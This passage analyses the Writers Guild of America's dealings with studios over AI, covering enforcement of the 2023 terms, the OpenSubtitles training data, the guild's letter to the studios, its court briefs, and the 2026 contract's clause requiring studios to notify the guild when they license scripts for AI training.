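August returned to the bargaining table in March 2026, about two and a half years after the 2023 terms took effect. Before the talks, he told The Hollywood Reporter that "those specific protections we won have held up". He also said the studios were not trying to replace writers with AI or "ingesting our scripts" to generate replacements. The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI* quotes the interview.

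### Enforcement of the 2023 terms

The guild had reported much the same. According to a 2025 article in Written By, WGA West's magazine, the guild had met individually with every major studio, as the 2023 contract allows, and had seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work with such material. Neither that article nor the guidance the WGA updated on 13 November 2026 mentions a grievance or arbitration over the AI terms.

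This is only weak evidence that nobody broke the rules. Labour disputes often end in private settlements, undisclosed AI text is hard to detect, and the guild relies heavily on what the studios choose to tell it at the meetings. The magazine's statement also doesn't cover the smaller companies that sign the MBA. But if a major studio were routinely handing AI drafts to writers, many writers, agents and producers would have to keep quiet about it. August was probably right about the big studios' normal practice, though isolated breaches could easily have gone unnoticed.

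It's harder to say how much of this restraint came from the contract. Studios may have avoided AI scripts because Article 72 removed the savings on fees, because they thought the scripts were bad, or because they worried about copyright in generated text. According to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*, union-covered television writing jobs still fell by 1,319 from 2023 to 2024, while studios were ordering fewer projects.

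The guild asks members to contact its research and policy department if a company asks them to use AI or gives them AI material. It also tells them to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, where writers propose projects aloud. Article 72 doesn't mention this kind of transcription, but the guild regards a transcript as equivalent to making the writer leave written material behind for free. So its objection is based on the older principle that companies have to pay for writing.

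### The subtitles and the letter to the studios

On 18 November 2024 The Atlantic published an article by Alex Reisner about OpenSubtitles, a data set with dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that had used it to train AI. August and Mazin (2025) discussed the article in *They Ate Our Scripts*, a podcast they recorded eleven days after it appeared. August explained that the text came from subtitles, not screenplays. People extract the subtitles from discs and streams, sometimes with software that reads the words off the screen, and upload them to a public database. He understood why developers wanted dialogue without "all the other goop around it", and noted that the database also helps people watch films in other languages. Mazin felt "general resignation" and didn't think anyone could stop it.

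The guild's leaders were angrier. On 11 December they wrote to the heads of Disney, Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount, NBCUniversal, Sony and Amazon MGM, accusing them of doing "nothing to stop this theft" and urging "immediate legal action". TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies* reproduces the letter. The guild based its legal argument on Article 50 of the MBA, under which the studios hold certain writers' reserved rights "in trust". It said these rights include the right to use the works to train AI, and that the studios therefore had a duty to protect them.

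The 2023 reservation clause only preserved the claim about training, but the letter was written as if that claim had already been won. The trust covers only writers who have reserved rights, whereas the guild wanted lawsuits over any member's work. The studios promised to join some television writers' lawsuits, but they didn't promise to start any.

A studio also had reason to reject this argument even if it wanted to sue. If it agreed that it held the training right in trust for a writer, it would concede that the writer owned that right. The studio could then hardly sell it to an AI company without the writer's consent.

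The studios either declined to comment on the letter or didn't respond to reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI* (2024). WGA West president Meredith Stiehm called the studios "negligent" in an interview quoted in Tubefilter's *As Hollywood writers seek AI lawsuits*. But Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and that December Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, which the guild praised. It isn't clear whether the guild's letter influenced either action, and the Midjourney suit concerned pictures of characters, not scripts.

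Disney also made a deal with OpenAI in December 2025, agreeing to invest $1 billion and let OpenAI's video generator, Sora, use more than 200 of its characters for three years, according to Laughing Place's *Disney and OpenAI*. The guild planned to meet Disney about the use of writers' work in these videos. August and Mazin (2026) recorded their reaction within days in *No Worries if Not*. August said he was "not excited" by distributors "making deals with AI companies to train models on our stuff". He could understand why Disney might want a "walled garden" for its characters, but thought it was too early for such large deals. Disney said the agreement barred OpenAI from training on its works, so his complaint about training didn't really apply to this deal.

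### The guild's court briefs

The guild also joined amicus briefs, in which outsiders to a case advise the court, in two disputes over AI training. The first, filed on 26 November 2025 with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and others, supported the plaintiff in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. A district court had rejected Ross's fair-use defence for copying Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a rival research tool. Ross's tool searched legal material and did not generate text, so the ruling was narrower than the WGA's description of it as a decision that training on copyrighted material without consent is not fair use.

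Nearly a year later, the guild joined two briefs in *The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*. The first, filed on 29 October 2026 with the actors', directors' and musicians' unions, described how unauthorized training harms their members. The second, filed the next day with WGA East, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and others, argued that the case has significant implications for other rightsholders. The newspaper's suit is one of a group of cases before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. On 4 September, the Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs had asked him to rule, without a trial, that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed authors' copyrights.

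A win for the plaintiffs would help screenwriters only indirectly. If a court ruled that the AI developers' use wasn't fair use, they would need to buy licences, which would make the studios' libraries more valuable. Whether writers got any of the licensing money would depend on the MBA.

### The 2026 negotiation

August co-chaired the 2026 negotiating committee with Danielle Sanchez-Witzel, a television writer. Ellen Stutzman, WGA West's executive director, was chief negotiator.

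In 2023 the guild had demanded a ban on training. August now wanted to "stake a claim" to "some payment for training and AI outputs based on our work". He accepted that the companies own the copyright, but compared the payment to residuals, which give writers a share when employers make money by reusing their work. This was close to the approach Mazin had recommended in 2023. It was also a better argument for most writers than separated rights, because writers can earn residuals from a script without owning any part of it.

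The two sides reached a tentative deal on 4 April, after three weeks of talks and without a strike. *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (Ulaby, 2026) reported that the committee approved it unanimously. Members ratified it later that month. August told TheWrap that this was his fifth contract cycle and that the companies "came ready to talk on day one". He said earlier cycles had included weeks when nothing got done.

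The guild's priority was its health fund, whose reserves had fallen by $122 million in two years. The studios agreed to contribute an estimated $280 million more. In return, the guild accepted a four-year contract, a year longer than usual, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. The contract runs until 1 May 2030.

The demand for pay for AI training stalled quickly. OpenAI had shut down Sora, ending the Disney deal, and the AMPTP cited this as evidence that studios hadn't made licensing a source of revenue. According to people with knowledge of the talks cited in TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*, the AMPTP didn't want to set a payment because no studio was about to launch a licensing partnership.

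This resembles the studios' answer in 2023 that the technology was too new to regulate, and Keyser's warning about waiting too long applies again. But it's hard to agree on how to divide revenue that doesn't exist yet, and a bad formula would have bound writers for four years.

### What happens when a studio licenses its scripts

The guild did win a new paragraph in Article 72. Under the Memorandum of Agreement (WGA, 2026), a company must notify the guild in writing if it grants a paid licence to a "non-affiliated third party" to train generative AI on literary material covered by the MBA. This applies only if the AI system is "public-facing" and "commercially available" and the purpose is to create new outputs. If the guild asks, the company must meet with it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

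If a studio licensed 500 screenplays to an independent AI developer for $20 million to train a public chatbot, the studio would have to tell the guild that it had granted the licence. But the clause sets no deadline and doesn't list what the notice must contain, so the guild might not learn the price or the titles until it asked.

The guild can then call a meeting, subject to a confidentiality agreement, and ask for a tenth of the fee, or an average of $4,000 per script. The studio has to discuss the request but can refuse it. The guild cannot veto the licence, and the developer may already have the scripts by the time the notice arrives.

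The notice would still be useful. The 2026 deal keeps the reservation clause, so the guild could respond by bringing a claim for any television writers with reserved rights. It could also use its right under labour law to request information, which might get it the licence terms. But it presumably couldn't strike over the studio's refusal before the contract expires.

The duty to notify covers only a few of the ways in which a script might end up in a training set:

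| Use of the scripts | Must the studio notify the guild? |
| --- | --- |
| An independent developer pays to train a public chatbot on them | Yes |
| The studio trains its own model on them | No |
| The studio licenses them to an AI company in the same corporate group | No |
| The studio lets a developer use them for nothing | No |
| A developer uses them to build a private tool for the studio | No |
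| A developer copies them without permission | No |

The biggest gap is training inside a studio or its corporate group. Amazon and Apple both develop AI and have companies on the list of signatories attached to the memorandum. The clause would let either pass scripts to its AI division without notifying the guild. Lionsgate announced in September 2024 that the AI company Runway would build it a model for work such as storyboarding. That model wouldn't require notice either if only the studio used it, even if Runway trained it on scripts. The guild can ask about these projects at its twice-yearly meetings with each company, but it had already won that right in 2023.

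Disney's deal with OpenAI had made licensing an urgent issue, but the deal probably wouldn't have triggered the notice, because Disney said it didn't allow training.

The guild's descriptions are again broader than the contract. According to the WGA summary, the new requirements cover licences for scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", but the clause mentions only literary material. A studio that licensed finished films without the scripts could therefore argue that it owed no notice. That could matter a lot, since the OpenSubtitles developers got their dialogue from finished films and shows. The guild's November guidance also suggests that the notice must include any payment for writers, whereas the contract leaves payment to the meeting.

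### Reactions to the AI terms

August presented the contract to Scriptnotes listeners in *Sidecast* on 10 April 2026. The episode notes describe him as "excited to share all the details" and link to the full memorandum. In an interview with TheWrap later that month, he called the contract a deal "to secure the future of our health plan". He defended the four-year term by noting that the guild had agreed to four-year contracts in the 1960s and 1970s and later returned to three-year ones.

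Others thought the AI gains were slight. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) called the contract summary "fairly light" on AI and said licensing would become "slightly more onerous" for studios. Low, McNulty and Jarvey, in *The WGA’s Surprise Deal*, a podcast from the trade publication The Ankler, also saw "limited movement on AI". This seems right, since August had asked for "some payment" in March and in April got a meeting about payment, "if any".

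The negotiators' partial answer was that the 2023 protections largely didn't need changing. TheWrap agreed and called them "watertight" for writers, which is too generous because a studio can still have AI revise a human writer's draft. Outside its AI article, the 2026 deal helps a little with this problem by extending the guaranteed second paid step to writers who get up to 225% of the minimum for a first draft, up from 200%.

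The length of the contract is harder to defend on AI grounds. In 2023 August argued that the guild couldn't wait three years to negotiate again, but he has now agreed to wait four. The wait is less dangerous this time because rules on pay and credit already exist, but the guild and the studios still haven't agreed on payment for AI training. Jonathan Handel, an entertainment lawyer interviewed by TheWrap, expected studios to hold off on major licensing deals until their lawyers were sure of the law on fair use. If the courts settle that question well before 2030, studios could sign their first big licences while the guild has only a right to discuss them.
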